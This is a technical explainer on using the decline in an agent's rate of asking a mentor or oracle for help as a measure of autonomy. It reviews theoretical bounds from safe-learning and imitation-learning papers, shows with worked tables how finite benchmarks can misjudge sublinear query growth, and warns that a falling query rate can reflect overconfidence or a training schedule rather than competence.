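# Query rate decay as a measure of growing agent autonomy

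## What is query rate decay, and why might it measure autonomy?

Query rate decay is the fall, over time, in how often an artificial agent consults an outside source of correct answers. At each step, the agent observes its situation and picks an action, which earns a reward, a number representing how well the action served the designers' purpose. The agent does not see the reward. It can consult a source that provides either the reward or the right action, and learn from the answer, but each query carries a penalty. An agent that learns well should need the source less over time. The speed of that fall might therefore measure autonomy, meaning how much the agent can do properly without help. A benchmark, a standard test for comparing agents, could score it.

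### The basic terms

The source is called an *oracle*. A *query* is one consultation of the oracle, initiated by the agent. An *intervention*, in which a human steps in to correct the agent or take over, is counted separately. Let qₜ equal 1 if the agent queries at step t and 0 if it does not. The *cumulative query count* up to step t is q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ. The *query rate* over a stretch of steps is the number of queries divided by the number of steps. The *horizon*, T, is the total number of steps in the run.

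*Regret* measures how much worse the agent does than a reference policy, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Researchers in this area handle the cost of queries inside regret in two ways. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, take the expected total reward of the human or system that the agent consults, subtract the agent's own, and start both from the same state. They keep the number of queries as a second, separate objective. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, fold queries into the same sum. Their simplest case is a bandit problem, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among a few options ("arms") that pay random rewards with unknown averages. Over n rounds,

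Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c·qₜ) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward the agent earned in round t, and c is the price of a query. The difference matters for scoring. With a price of c = 2, skipping a query pays off whenever the answer would have saved less than two units of reward over the rest of the run, so errors and queries trade against each other at a fixed rate. With two separate objectives there is no such rate, and someone has to decide how to rank an agent that asks little and errs a bit more.

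### Oracles that return rewards and mentors that return actions

In Krueger and colleagues' setup, the agent first chooses an action and then decides whether to accept a penalty to see the reward from that action. It can ask only about the action it has chosen, so it has to take a bad action to find out that it is bad.

A *mentor* is another kind of oracle, one that shows the action it would take in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues let the agent see the mentor's action before choosing its own, so it can avoid a disastrous action without ever trying it. They are concerned with errors that later success can't make up for, such as a self-driving car's crash. In the earlier *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) went further and hid the payoffs from the agent entirely, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

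Query counts from the two kinds of oracle are not directly comparable. Suppose an agent with no prior knowledge must choose among ten actions. Even if rewards are free of noise, it may need ten reward queries to find the best action, while a single mentor query gives it a sensible action to copy. But the mentor's answer doesn't show how much worse the other nine actions are, and the mentor may be mistaken (both papers allow for a mentor whose policy is not the best one). The query rate of an agent with a reward oracle could well decline more slowly than that of an agent with a mentor, without the first agent being a worse learner.

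### Where the idea comes from

The oldest form of the problem in the safety literature is *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In the semi-supervised version, it sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but is still evaluated on the reward from all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) set out the framework, drawing heavily on an informal essay by Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper. The reward may be visible on a random subset of episodes, or the agent may choose which rewards to see. *Concrete Problems* treats the second, active version as more interesting, and aims to use few feedback requests and little training time.

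Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The *true reward* is what the designers want, here the verdict of a person who has inspected the room for hours. Nobody can provide that for every training episode. The robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the verdict fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt also predicts it with even less effort. Each of these is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in that the agent can optimise between observations of the true reward. This is one explanation of why queries should become less frequent: the agent replaces answers that are hard to get with predictions that are easy to make. The remaining queries catch cases where a proxy is wrong. For example, a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well on visible dirt, and only the occasional detailed inspection reveals that the room isn't clean.

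In *active reinforcement learning*, which Krueger and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2016, an agent incurs a query cost c each time it observes a reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, motivate this with a medical trial of two treatments. The treatments are cheap to give, but having doctors evaluate whether they worked costs £5,000 per additional patient. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny, and at some point another evaluation is not worth £5,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no term for the cost of evaluation, so active reinforcement learning adds one. At each step t, the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward rₜ. If it observes the reward (qₜ = 1), it receives rₜ − c. If it doesn't (qₜ = 0), the reward still counts towards its return, which is the sum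 of rₜ − c·qₜ over the run.

When c is large compared with any reward the agent could get, the agent should never query and should rely on what it already believes. When c is very small, it can always query. For values of c in between, the right number of queries depends on the environment as much as on the agent. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small mazes in which the agent has a choice only at a single fork. If the fork comes at the end, the agent can't avoid any of the earlier steps, so knowing their rewards wouldn't change what it does, and it should query only at the fork. If the fork comes at the start, every later reward affects which branch the agent should take, so it should query everywhere. Two equally good agents in these two mazes would produce very different query curves.

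In this set-up, the oracle always answers if the agent accepts the penalty for asking. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) uses a later extension that drops this assumption. A separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees the reward. The agent might see it only after pressing a button, or only where there are sensors. If a human supervisor goes home, the agent stops seeing rewards even though its task hasn't changed. A benchmark for query rate decay would have to keep its oracle available throughout, or record when it was not, because an absent supervisor and a competent agent could otherwise produce the same drop in queries.

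### What a total hides

Most of the work above measures querying by its total cost. Two agents might each run for 1,000 steps and make 100 queries.

| Steps | Front-loaded agent: queries | Query rate | Steady agent: queries | Query rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 60 | 30% | 20 | 10% |
| 201–400 | 25 | 12.5% | 20 | 10% |
| 401–600 | 10 | 5% | 20 | 10% |
| 601–800 | 4 | 2% | 20 | 10% |
| 801–1,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 20 | 10% |
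| Whole run | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |

Both agents make the same total number of queries, but their query rates are quite different by the end of the run. If each kept to its final rate for another 1,000 steps, the first would make 5 more queries and the second 100. That difference matters when choosing which agent to leave running with a busy supervisor.

The return that Schulze and Evans define subtracts 100c for both agents, regardless of when they query. Krueger and colleagues also allow for discounting, which multiplies rewards and query costs by a factor slightly below one for every step of delay. Early queries then count more than late ones, so discounting penalizes a decaying query rate more than a steady one. With a factor of 0.999 per step, and queries spread evenly within each block, the front-loaded agent loses about 81c and the steady one about 63c. The front-loaded agent gets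 the higher return only if what it learns early raises its later rewards by more than the difference.

Recent measures for agents built on language models are also mostly unaffected by the order in which queries arrive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) scores autonomy by the total number of human interventions on tasks the agent completed, and by the share of tasks it completes with at most k interventions each. If queries count as interventions and each 1,000-step run counts as one successful task, both agents pass at k = 100 and fail at k = 99. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) score the quality of an agent's questions by combining the share that target a real gap in its instructions with the share of gaps that the questions resolve. This measures judgment better than a raw count does, but shuffling the times at which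 the questions arrive doesn't change the score either.

*MatHarness* (2026), a study of automated research in materials science, comes closer. It separates human interventions into one-time capability building, such as a technical fix that the researchers then write into a reusable routine, and oversight that recurs in every run. It argues that only the recurring oversight measures continuing autonomy, and that combining the two overstates how much ongoing oversight the system needs. The front-loaded agent's first 60 queries resemble the one-time interventions, but not exactly, because *MatHarness* sorts interventions by kind, which requires a person to judge each one. A query curve doesn't require those judgments, but it therefore doesn't show why a query happened.

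### Three meanings of "over time"

The table describes decline across the steps of a single run, whereas theorists usually mean decline across runs of increasing length. When Plaut and colleagues require that the agent become self-sufficient, they mean that total queries divided by the run length T go to zero as T grows, a property known as *sublinear query growth*. Their algorithm is given T in advance. An agent that spaces √T queries evenly over a run queries on 10% of steps when T = 100, on 1% when T = 10,000 and on 0.1% when T = 1,000,000. Its query growth is sublinear, but its query rate is flat within each run. An agent whose rate drops from 30% to 5% in the first thousand steps and then stays at 5% shows a clear decline within a run, but its query growth is linear.

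Engineers tend to compare successive training rounds or versions of a model, often by counting interventions. *ARMADA* (2025), a system for robots that share control with humans, cut its human intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points over three evaluation rounds with fine-tuning in between, against 8.8 points for a comparison system named Sirius. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that among the company's own staff, interventions per session with its coding agent, Claude Code, fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent changes over the course of these comparisons, and other conditions may change too. Anthropic cautions that this happens with a related measure, how long Claude Code works before it stops, because the users, the difficulty of their tasks and the product all change at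 once.

Sometimes the training procedure itself makes a model rely less on help. In *EAPO* (2025), a method for training a model that can call on an expert, the expert's reply at training step s reaches the model with probability 1/s. By step 100, the model receives only about one reply in a hundred. The stated purpose is to make the model absorb what the expert taught it, which may work. But the schedule is partly responsible for any fall in expert calls, so the fall alone is weak evidence that the model has learned enough to work without the expert.

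### The case for scoring decay, and the obvious doubt

A falling query rate might indicate growing autonomy because a learner should need less help over time. Plaut and colleagues explain how this could happen by assuming that what the mentor does in one situation is a good guide to similar situations, and a worse guide as the situations grow less alike. The agent asks for help when its present situation is far from any it has asked about before. Each answer covers a small neighbourhood of situations, so unfamiliar ones become rarer. Under further assumptions, they prove that such an agent's query rate and its regret per step can both go to zero. The regret result matters because an agent that asks less has plausibly learned something if it also does as well as its mentor.

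Query rate decay may not measure autonomy, because an agent can simply stop asking. Schulze and Evans show how easily this happens even when nobody intends it. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from experience. An action with a query attached always earns c less than the same action without one, and the estimate doesn't account for what the agent learns from the answer. The agent therefore learns to avoid queries in all cases, including those where it needs many answers. If it began by trying actions at random, its query rate would start high and drop steeply, which a decay score would reward.

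Language models can also ask too little. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured pieces of information in 150 database tasks and gave each model a tool for asking a simulated human. With all the information supplied, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86.0% of the tasks within three attempts. When it had to decide for itself when to ask, its questions resolved only 14.0% of the gaps and it solved 5.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61.2% of the gaps and solved 39.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex found fewer of the gaps even though it needed the missing information. The mix of tasks also affects how often an agent asks. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the query rate could fall during a run because the tasks get easier, even if the agent learns nothing.

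A query curve therefore needs to be paired with a second measure, and the natural choice is the *unqueried error rate*, the share of steps decided without a query on which the agent acts wrongly. Two agents with the front-loaded pattern from the table would each make one query in the last 200 steps and decide the other 199 alone. If one acts wrongly on 2 of those 199 steps and the other on 80, their query curves are identical, but their unqueried error rates are about 1% and 40%.

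## What does theory guarantee about an agent that asks less and less?

Theorists also judge an agent's queries together with its mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues require both the agent's expected regret and its expected number of queries to be sublinear in T.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. An agent that queries on every step and copies the answer has no regret, but it always depends on the mentor. An agent that never queries meets the condition on queries but may crash on the first step.

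The definition of regret also matters. In a problem that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some earlier work compares the agent with a reference policy only on the states that the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor separately from the same starting state, so an agent in Hell falls behind a mentor in Heaven on each of the remaining T − 1 steps. The agent needs a mentor in this problem because it can't tell which action leads where until it has tried one, and then it can't go back.

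### Why an agent that rarely asks may be almost certain to fail

Without further assumptions, no agent can meet both conditions. The proof is in the earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where Plaut and colleagues give the agent a single goal, to avoid irreparable errors. On each step the agent sees an input and either picks an action or queries the mentor. The payoff of an action is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe on that step. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the overall chance of getting through the run. Regret in this proof is a difference between two such chances:

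Regret = (mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe) − (agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe).

For any algorithm whose number of queries grows sublinearly in T, the worst-case expected regret provably approaches 1 as T grows. Regret cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the mentor is certain to be safe and the agent is certain to fail.

The proof constructs an environment in which an answer in one region doesn't help the agent in another. Inputs are random points between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses between two actions. The proof divides the line into f equal sections and tosses a coin in each to decide which action is safe. The other action's risk rises from zero at the section's edges to L/(2f) in the middle. The constant L limits how quickly risk can change between neighbouring inputs. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses can be independent, so a query reveals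 the safe action only for its own section. If the agent makes g queries, at least f − g sections receive none, and the agent can only guess in those.

The number of sections, f, can be neither too small nor too large. With too few sections, the agent can query them all. With as many as T, each wrong action carries so little risk that an agent that is wrong on every step would still survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), or 61% when L = 1. Plaut and colleagues choose f = √(gT). When g is sublinear, f grows faster than the number of queries, so the agent never asks about most sections. But f grows more slowly than T, so the small risks add up without limit.

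For example, take a run of a million steps, an agent that makes 1,000 queries, and L = 1. The line then has about 31,600 sections, and the agent learns the safe action in at most 1,000 of them. It acts wrongly on roughly 484,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 126,000, too small to notice in a short test. Together, these risks leave the agent with about a 2% chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe, compared with 100% for the mentor. The agent also gets no warning because it never sees its payoffs. In practice, one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

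The result holds even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so the difficulty doesn't come from a changing environment. But the upper limit on regret depends on how regret is defined. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Plaut and colleagues presented a definition that subtracts the logarithms of the two chances. Under that definition, regret in the environment above would grow without limit as the agent's chance of survival approached zero.

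A benchmark designer can reasonably expect a falling query rate only if the tasks share a pattern that a limited number of answers can reveal. If the correct answer to each task is random and independent of the others, an agent that asks less over time is guessing more.

### Two assumptions that make fewer queries safe

The positive result rests on one assumption about how costly a mistake can be and another about how hard the mentor's behaviour is to learn. The assumption about cost, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*, puts a number on how good a guide the mentor's action in one situation is to similar situations. Let s be the agent's present state, s′ another state, π(s) the mentor's action in s, and μ(s, a) the payoff of action a in s. Then

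|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · (distance between s and s′).

The left side is what the agent stands to lose in s by copying what the mentor does in s′. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the description of the states would have to place the two spots far apart for the assumption to hold. The agent doesn't need to know L or have the description, but it must be able to measure how far its present state is from the ones it has asked about.

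The coin-toss environment already satisfies local generalization, since the risk of a wrong action rises only gradually from the edge of a section. This assumption limits how harmful each mistake can be, but not how many mistakes the agent makes. To limit the number, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

A standard measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Suppose a driver brakes whenever the distance to the next car falls below some cutoff, and the agent doesn't know the cutoff. For any one distance, some cutoffs make the driver brake and others don't, but no cutoff makes the driver brake at 40 metres and carry on at 20. The class of cutoff rules therefore has a VC dimension of 1, and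 every answer narrows down the rule for all distances at once. In the environment with the coin tosses, any combination of safe actions is possible across the f sections, so the VC dimension is f, which grows with T.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are not too concentrated. This means that, for some fixed σ above zero, no set of states may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under a fixed baseline distribution. Without this limit, an opponent could keep choosing distances from the shrinking range where the cutoff might still lie. If an opponent may choose the states freely, Plaut and colleagues instead require a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner. Cutoff rules on a continuous line do not meet this stricter requirement.

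Local generalization is necessary even when the policy class is simple. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with sublinear queries, even for some classes with finite VC dimension.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The agent begins with a finite list of candidate policies that closely approximates the whole class. It gives every candidate the same weight and starts with an empty memory. In the version for two actions, each step then goes as follows:

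1. The agent observes its state and draws a proposed action at random, with probabilities given by the total weight of the candidates that favour each action.
2. It searches its memory for the nearest state in which the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state and the answer.
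4. If the state is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action.
5. In either case, with probability k/T, the agent uses a query to update its weights. Candidates that disagree with the mentor lose weight relative to those that agree.

The search in step 2 looks for a similar situation in which the driver took the action the agent now proposes. Suppose the agent proposes to carry on at 30 metres and remembers that the driver braked at 29. That memory is close, but it doesn't support carrying on. If the distance nearest to 30 metres at which the driver carried on was 45 metres, and ε is 5, the agent must ask.

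The random queries in step 5 reduce the number of mistakes by making the candidates with most weight agree with the mentor. On a familiar state, the agent takes its proposed action even when a random query has just shown it the mentor's action. Its expected number of mistakes is of order (T/k) · (d log k + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension. The check for unfamiliar states reduces the damage, since a mistake in a familiar state adds at most L · ε to the risk. Multiplying the expected number of mistakes by L · ε gives a limit on the total risk.

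More random queries mean fewer mistakes, and a smaller ε means cheaper ones, but both require more help. For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues choose

k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)).

With these choices, the total risk in the catastrophe problem is, up to a logarithmic factor, of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), so it goes to zero as T grows. The expected number of queries is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

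The algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor when rewards and irreversible errors both matter. After an irreversible error, the agent may lose up to one unit of reward on every remaining step, so the regret in reward can be about T times the risk of such an error. The total risk therefore has to vanish, not just the average risk per step. Multiplying the total risk by T gives a sublinear regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again apart from a logarithmic factor. Plaut and colleagues believe this guarantee is the first of its kind for an environment with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets.

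If n = 1, T = 1,000,000, and all constants and logarithms are set to 1, the agent makes about 31,600 random queries and ε is 0.001. About 32 mistakes remain, each adding at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of at most about 3%. The true constants could make these figures much larger, so the example shows how the quantities scale, not what a real system would do.

The exponent gets close to 1 quickly as n increases. The table uses the same simplification.

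| Numbers describing a state (n) | Order of the query count | Query rate at T = 1,000,000 | Horizon at which the rate reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(3/4) | 3.2% | 10^8 steps |
| 2 | T^(5/6) | 10% | 10^12 steps |
| 5 | T^(11/12) | 32% | 10^24 steps |
| 10 | T^(21/22) | 53% | 10^44 steps |

A self-driving car's camera image contains far more than ten numbers, though a good description of the situation might need fewer. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n, the number of values describing a state, is large, because the agent starts with no knowledge and must cover the whole space of situations with queries. They suggest that earlier data would help considerably. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of distance between states. Real agents often fail to notice that a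 situation is unfamiliar, so a falling query rate may reflect overconfidence rather than competence.

The difficulty of covering a space disappears when there are only finitely many states. If the mentor always acts the same way in the same state, an agent could ask once in each new state and copy the answer from then on. In an environment with 10,000 states, it would make at most 10,000 queries, however long the run, and do exactly as well as the mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues' summary, Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that an agent in this setting can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor is mediocre, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy assumes a finite number of hypotheses about the environment. The bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of states, so it guarantees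 little for an agent that almost never meets the same situation twice.

### The query rate hardly falls within a run

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm meets both conditions while asking almost as often at the end of a run as at the beginning. In the example with a million steps, the probability of a random query stays at 3.2% throughout, so each tenth of the run contains about 3,160 random queries. Queries about unfamiliar states become rarer, but there are only on the order of 1,000 of them in total, because it takes about 1,000 intervals of length 0.001 to cover a line of length 1.

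Even if all 1,000 fell in the first tenth of the run, the query rate would be about 4.2% in that tenth and 3.2% in each of the others. With states spread evenly over the line, nearly all of the 1,000 would fall within the first 10,000 steps. Someone who compared the first 10,000 steps with the next 10,000 would therefore see the rate drop from about 13% to 3%, where it would stay for the remaining 98% of the run. A decay score for this agent would depend heavily on which parts of the run the evaluator compared.

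The earlier algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe* asks for more help than the newer one and takes less risk. For n = 1, its queries are of order T^(5/6) and its regret is of order T^(−1/3). With a million steps and constants set to 1, that means 100,000 queries and a 1% risk, compared with about 31,600 queries and a 3% risk for the newer algorithm. Both agents become self-sufficient in the formal sense, but their query rates don't decline much during a run.

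The agent spreads its random queries evenly because it uses them as a sample to estimate how often each candidate policy would disagree with the mentor over the whole run. If all the queries came early, the sample would contain no information about later states, and the assumptions don't guarantee that later states resemble earlier ones. The case for early queries is stronger when inputs come independently from one fixed distribution. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) makes that assumption and studies an agent that either calls an expert and incurs a penalty or guesses without feedback.

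The query rate in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm falls as the horizon T grows because the agent uses T to set k and ε. If T is unknown, a standard approach is to guess a horizon, run until it ends, then double it and restart. Suppose the first block has 1,000 steps and n = 1. The random query rate is about 17.8% in the first block, 15.0% in the second, 12.6% in the third and 3.7% by the tenth, which has 512,000 steps. Each doubling reduces the rate by about 16%, so halving it takes a block sixteen times as long. If the agent also empties its memory at each restart, queries about unfamiliar states jump at the start of every block.

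The query rate falls within a run, but, as with EAPO, a schedule causes much of the fall. An agent that ignored all the mentor's answers would make random queries at the same declining rate. Only the queries about unfamiliar states depend on the agent's experience.

Doubling also creates a safety problem. Plaut and colleagues state that it removes the need to know T, which is straightforward for the number of queries. But they also stress that the total risk of catastrophe goes to zero as the horizon grows, not as the agent takes more steps within a run. An agent that runs a 10% risk in its first block cannot undo it later. If the mentor always acts optimally, the agent's total regret can only grow during a run, so extending the run cannot bring it to zero. A longer first block reduces the remaining risk but doesn't eliminate it. Choosing the first block for an agent whose working life has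 no planned end therefore means deciding how much risk to accept.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) takes a different approach, which needs no horizon. Its agent tries to act as its mentor would, in an environment that never resets. The agent starts with a list of models of the mentor, each of which assigns probabilities to the mentor's next action given everything that has happened so far. Each model has a prior weight, which reflects how plausible it is before any evidence, and the weights sum to 1. Whenever the mentor acts, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the models that gave that action the highest probability.

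At each step, the agent considers only the leading models. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α includes more models. The agent picks each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

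Suppose there are two leading models and two actions. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives 0.5 and 0.5. The agent takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and queries with the remaining probability of 0.2. It would never query if the models agreed exactly, and it would always query if one were certain of the first action and the other of the second. The query rate therefore directly measures how much the leading models disagree. It falls because the answers have eliminated wrong models or brought the leading models' predictions together, not because a schedule lowers it.

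Let θₜ be the probability of a query at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θₜ³ over an infinite run is at most

B = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions and w is the prior weight of the true model of the mentor. The agent could not query at a constant rate forever, because even a rate of 1% adds a millionth to the sum on every step and would eventually exceed any finite B. The total number of queries may still be infinite. If θₜ = 1/√t, for instance, the cubes add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of queries grows like 2√T.

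The bound on cubes implies a bound on the expected number of queries. For a fixed sum of cubes over T steps, the sum of the probabilities themselves is largest when they are all equal. This is a case of Hölder's inequality:

θ₁ + … + θ_T ≤ T^(2/3) · (θ₁³ + … + θ_T³)^(1/3).

Taking expectations on both sides, and using the fact that the average of a cube root is at most the cube root of the average, gives

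expected queries ≤ B^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

This bound is sublinear in T, and its exponent does not depend on how many numbers describe a state. But an agent cannot make more than T queries in T steps, so the bound is only informative once T exceeds B. With two actions, α = 0.1 and w = 0.001, B is about 48 million, so the bound still allows a query on every step of a run that long. Guaranteeing an average query rate of at most 10% requires a run a thousand times longer, about 48 billion steps, and guaranteeing 1% requires about 48 trillion.

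Even these figures are too favourable, because with α = 0.1 and w = 0.001 the agent has no guarantee of imitating its mentor well. Cohen and colleagues show that the true model stays among the leading ones throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is informative only if α is smaller than w. To guarantee a probability of at least 99%, the designers must reduce α to 0.00001, which raises B to about 4.8 × 10^19. At a billion steps per second, it would take about 1,500 years before the bound on queries ruled anything out. B rises this quickly because each tenfold reduction in α increases it a thousandfold. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether this cubic dependence is necessary or a result of their method of proof.

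Cohen and colleagues' toy example suggests that the bound is extremely loose. The agent sends restaurant preferences to a booking team on behalf of three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. Its mentor is a travel agent with a good sense of what the clients want, and it has about half a million possible models of that mentor. With α set at 10^(−14), the agent queried about 487 times per run on average over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. Clients want a recommendation on three-eighths of the steps, so the agent queried on about 4% of the steps that required a real decision. If all the models start with equal weight, B is about 2 × 10^50, so the theorem would have allowed a query on every step.

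The example is also easier than imitating a real mentor, because the agent's list contains an exactly correct model. Cohen and colleagues assume this for all their theorems and concede that it is often unrealistic. If the list had no correct model, the leading models might come to agree on something false, and the agent would then stop asking without having learned to imitate the mentor.

The theorem guarantees sublinear queries and good imitation without limiting the VC dimension, yet it is consistent with the negative result about the coin tosses because B depends on the prior weight of the true model. With f sections and two actions, there are 2^f possible mentors. Their weights sum to 1, so at least one mentor has a weight of at most 2^(−f), and for that mentor B is larger than 2^f. With 31,600 sections, 2^f far exceeds any feasible number of steps. In the negative result, the worst-case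 mentor changes as T grows, and its prior weight is always too small for the bound to help. Cohen and colleagues instead fix one mentor and let the run continue, so the agent eventually has enough time. An agent can therefore become self-sufficient with every individual mentor even though no single run length is enough for all of them.

The safety guarantees also differ in kind. Plaut and colleagues bound how much more likely a catastrophe is under the agent than under the mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove that events extremely unlikely under the mentor remain unlikely under the imitator, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones. Their bound on an event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the mentor, so when α is small enough to be cautious, the bound is useful only for events that the mentor would practically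 never cause.

A guarantee that queries will decline can be weak, as an earlier agent by two of the same researchers shows. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that learns from both rewards and a mentor. It keeps the most plausible models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among them. It defers to the mentor when a sampled estimate of the mentor's future reward exceeds that worst-case reward by a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of deferring goes to zero, but they don't prove how quickly. An agent could ask on every one of its first billion steps and still satisfy the theorem, so no finite record of queries could disprove the guarantee.

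## Can a finite test show that queries grow sublinearly?

A finite test can't show this by itself. Sublinear query growth is a claim about what happens as the horizon T grows without limit, and every benchmark stops at some finite T. If an agent's query rate has fallen with each increase in the horizon up to a million steps, it might keep falling in longer runs or settle at 1%, and the results so far would look the same either way. Test results therefore support sublinear growth only together with an assumption about how the curve continues. A test can measure how quickly queries grow between one horizon and another. Since the theoretical bounds are powers of T, the natural quantity to estimate is the exponent.

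### The growth exponent

Let Q(T) be the expected number of queries in a run of T steps. Between two horizons T₁ and T₂, the *growth exponent* is

b = log(Q(T₂) / Q(T₁)) / log(T₂ / T₁).

This exponent is the slope of the line between the two points on a graph of log queries against log horizon. If Q(T) = c·T^b, the slope is b everywhere. An exponent of 1 means queries grow in proportion to the horizon, and an exponent of 0.5 means a hundred times as many steps bring ten times as many queries. Each tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the average query rate by 10^(b−1), which is 0.32 for an exponent of 0.5 and 0.79 for an exponent of 0.9.

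To estimate the exponent, an evaluator can choose horizons a constant factor apart, such as 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and run the agent several times at each, clearing its memory before each run. The evaluator then averages the query counts at each horizon and fits a straight line to the logarithms of these averages against the logarithms of the horizons.

If the agent knows the run length T in advance, measuring the exponent requires a separate run for each value of T. The algorithm by Plaut and colleagues spreads its random queries evenly over a run, so fitting the cumulative query counts from several points in one long run would give an exponent close to 1. Across runs of different lengths, the same algorithm's exponent is 3/4 when one number describes a state. An agent that doesn't know T behaves the same in the first 1,000 steps of a long run as in a 1,000-step run, so one long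 run can replace several. But the count at 10,000 steps then includes the count at 1,000, so a fit that treats the two as independent will misstate the uncertainty in the exponent.

### Two agents that a short test would misjudge

Suppose an agent queries at step t with probability 0.02 + 0.28·e^(−t/200). Its query rate starts at about 30% and falls close to its floor of 2% within about a thousand steps. Over a long run of T steps, it makes about 0.02·T + 56 queries, so the total grows linearly.

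For comparison, an agent that makes exactly T^(21/22) queries has sublinear query growth. This is the order of Plaut and colleagues' bound when ten numbers describe a state, with constants set to 1.

| Horizon | Floor agent: queries | Query rate | Exponent since previous row | T^(21/22) agent: queries | Query rate | Exponent since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% | – | 731 | 73% | – |
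| 10,000 | 256 | 2.6% | 0.53 | 6,579 | 66% | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 2,056 | 2.1% | 0.90 | 59,255 | 59% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,056 | 2.0% | 0.99 | 533,670 | 53% | 0.95 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, the floor agent's queries seem to grow roughly like √T. Extrapolating from that range gives about 2,900 queries in a million steps, but the agent would make about 20,000. Fitting one line through these two points and a third at 100,000 steps gives an exponent of 0.72, which still looks safely sublinear and hides the bend in the curve.

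The exponents for successive pairs of horizons are more informative because they rise, but a rising exponent doesn't prove that growth is linear. An agent that makes T/ln T queries has sublinear growth, since its query rate, 1/ln T, goes to zero. Yet its exponent also rises, from 0.88 to 0.90 to 0.92 over the same three intervals. Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, its exponent matches the floor agent's to two decimal places, even though the floor agent's queries grow linearly.

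How long a test must run to detect a floor depends on the height of the floor, which the evaluator doesn't know. In the example, queries from the floor outnumber the 56 early ones only after 2,800 steps. If the floor were 0.1%, it would take 56,000. A test can at least put an upper bound on the floor. If an agent makes no queries in 10,000 consecutive steps late in a run, its rate there is probably below 0.03%, because at that rate it would have had a 95% chance of making at least one. A longer stretch without queries lowers this bound but never brings it to zero.

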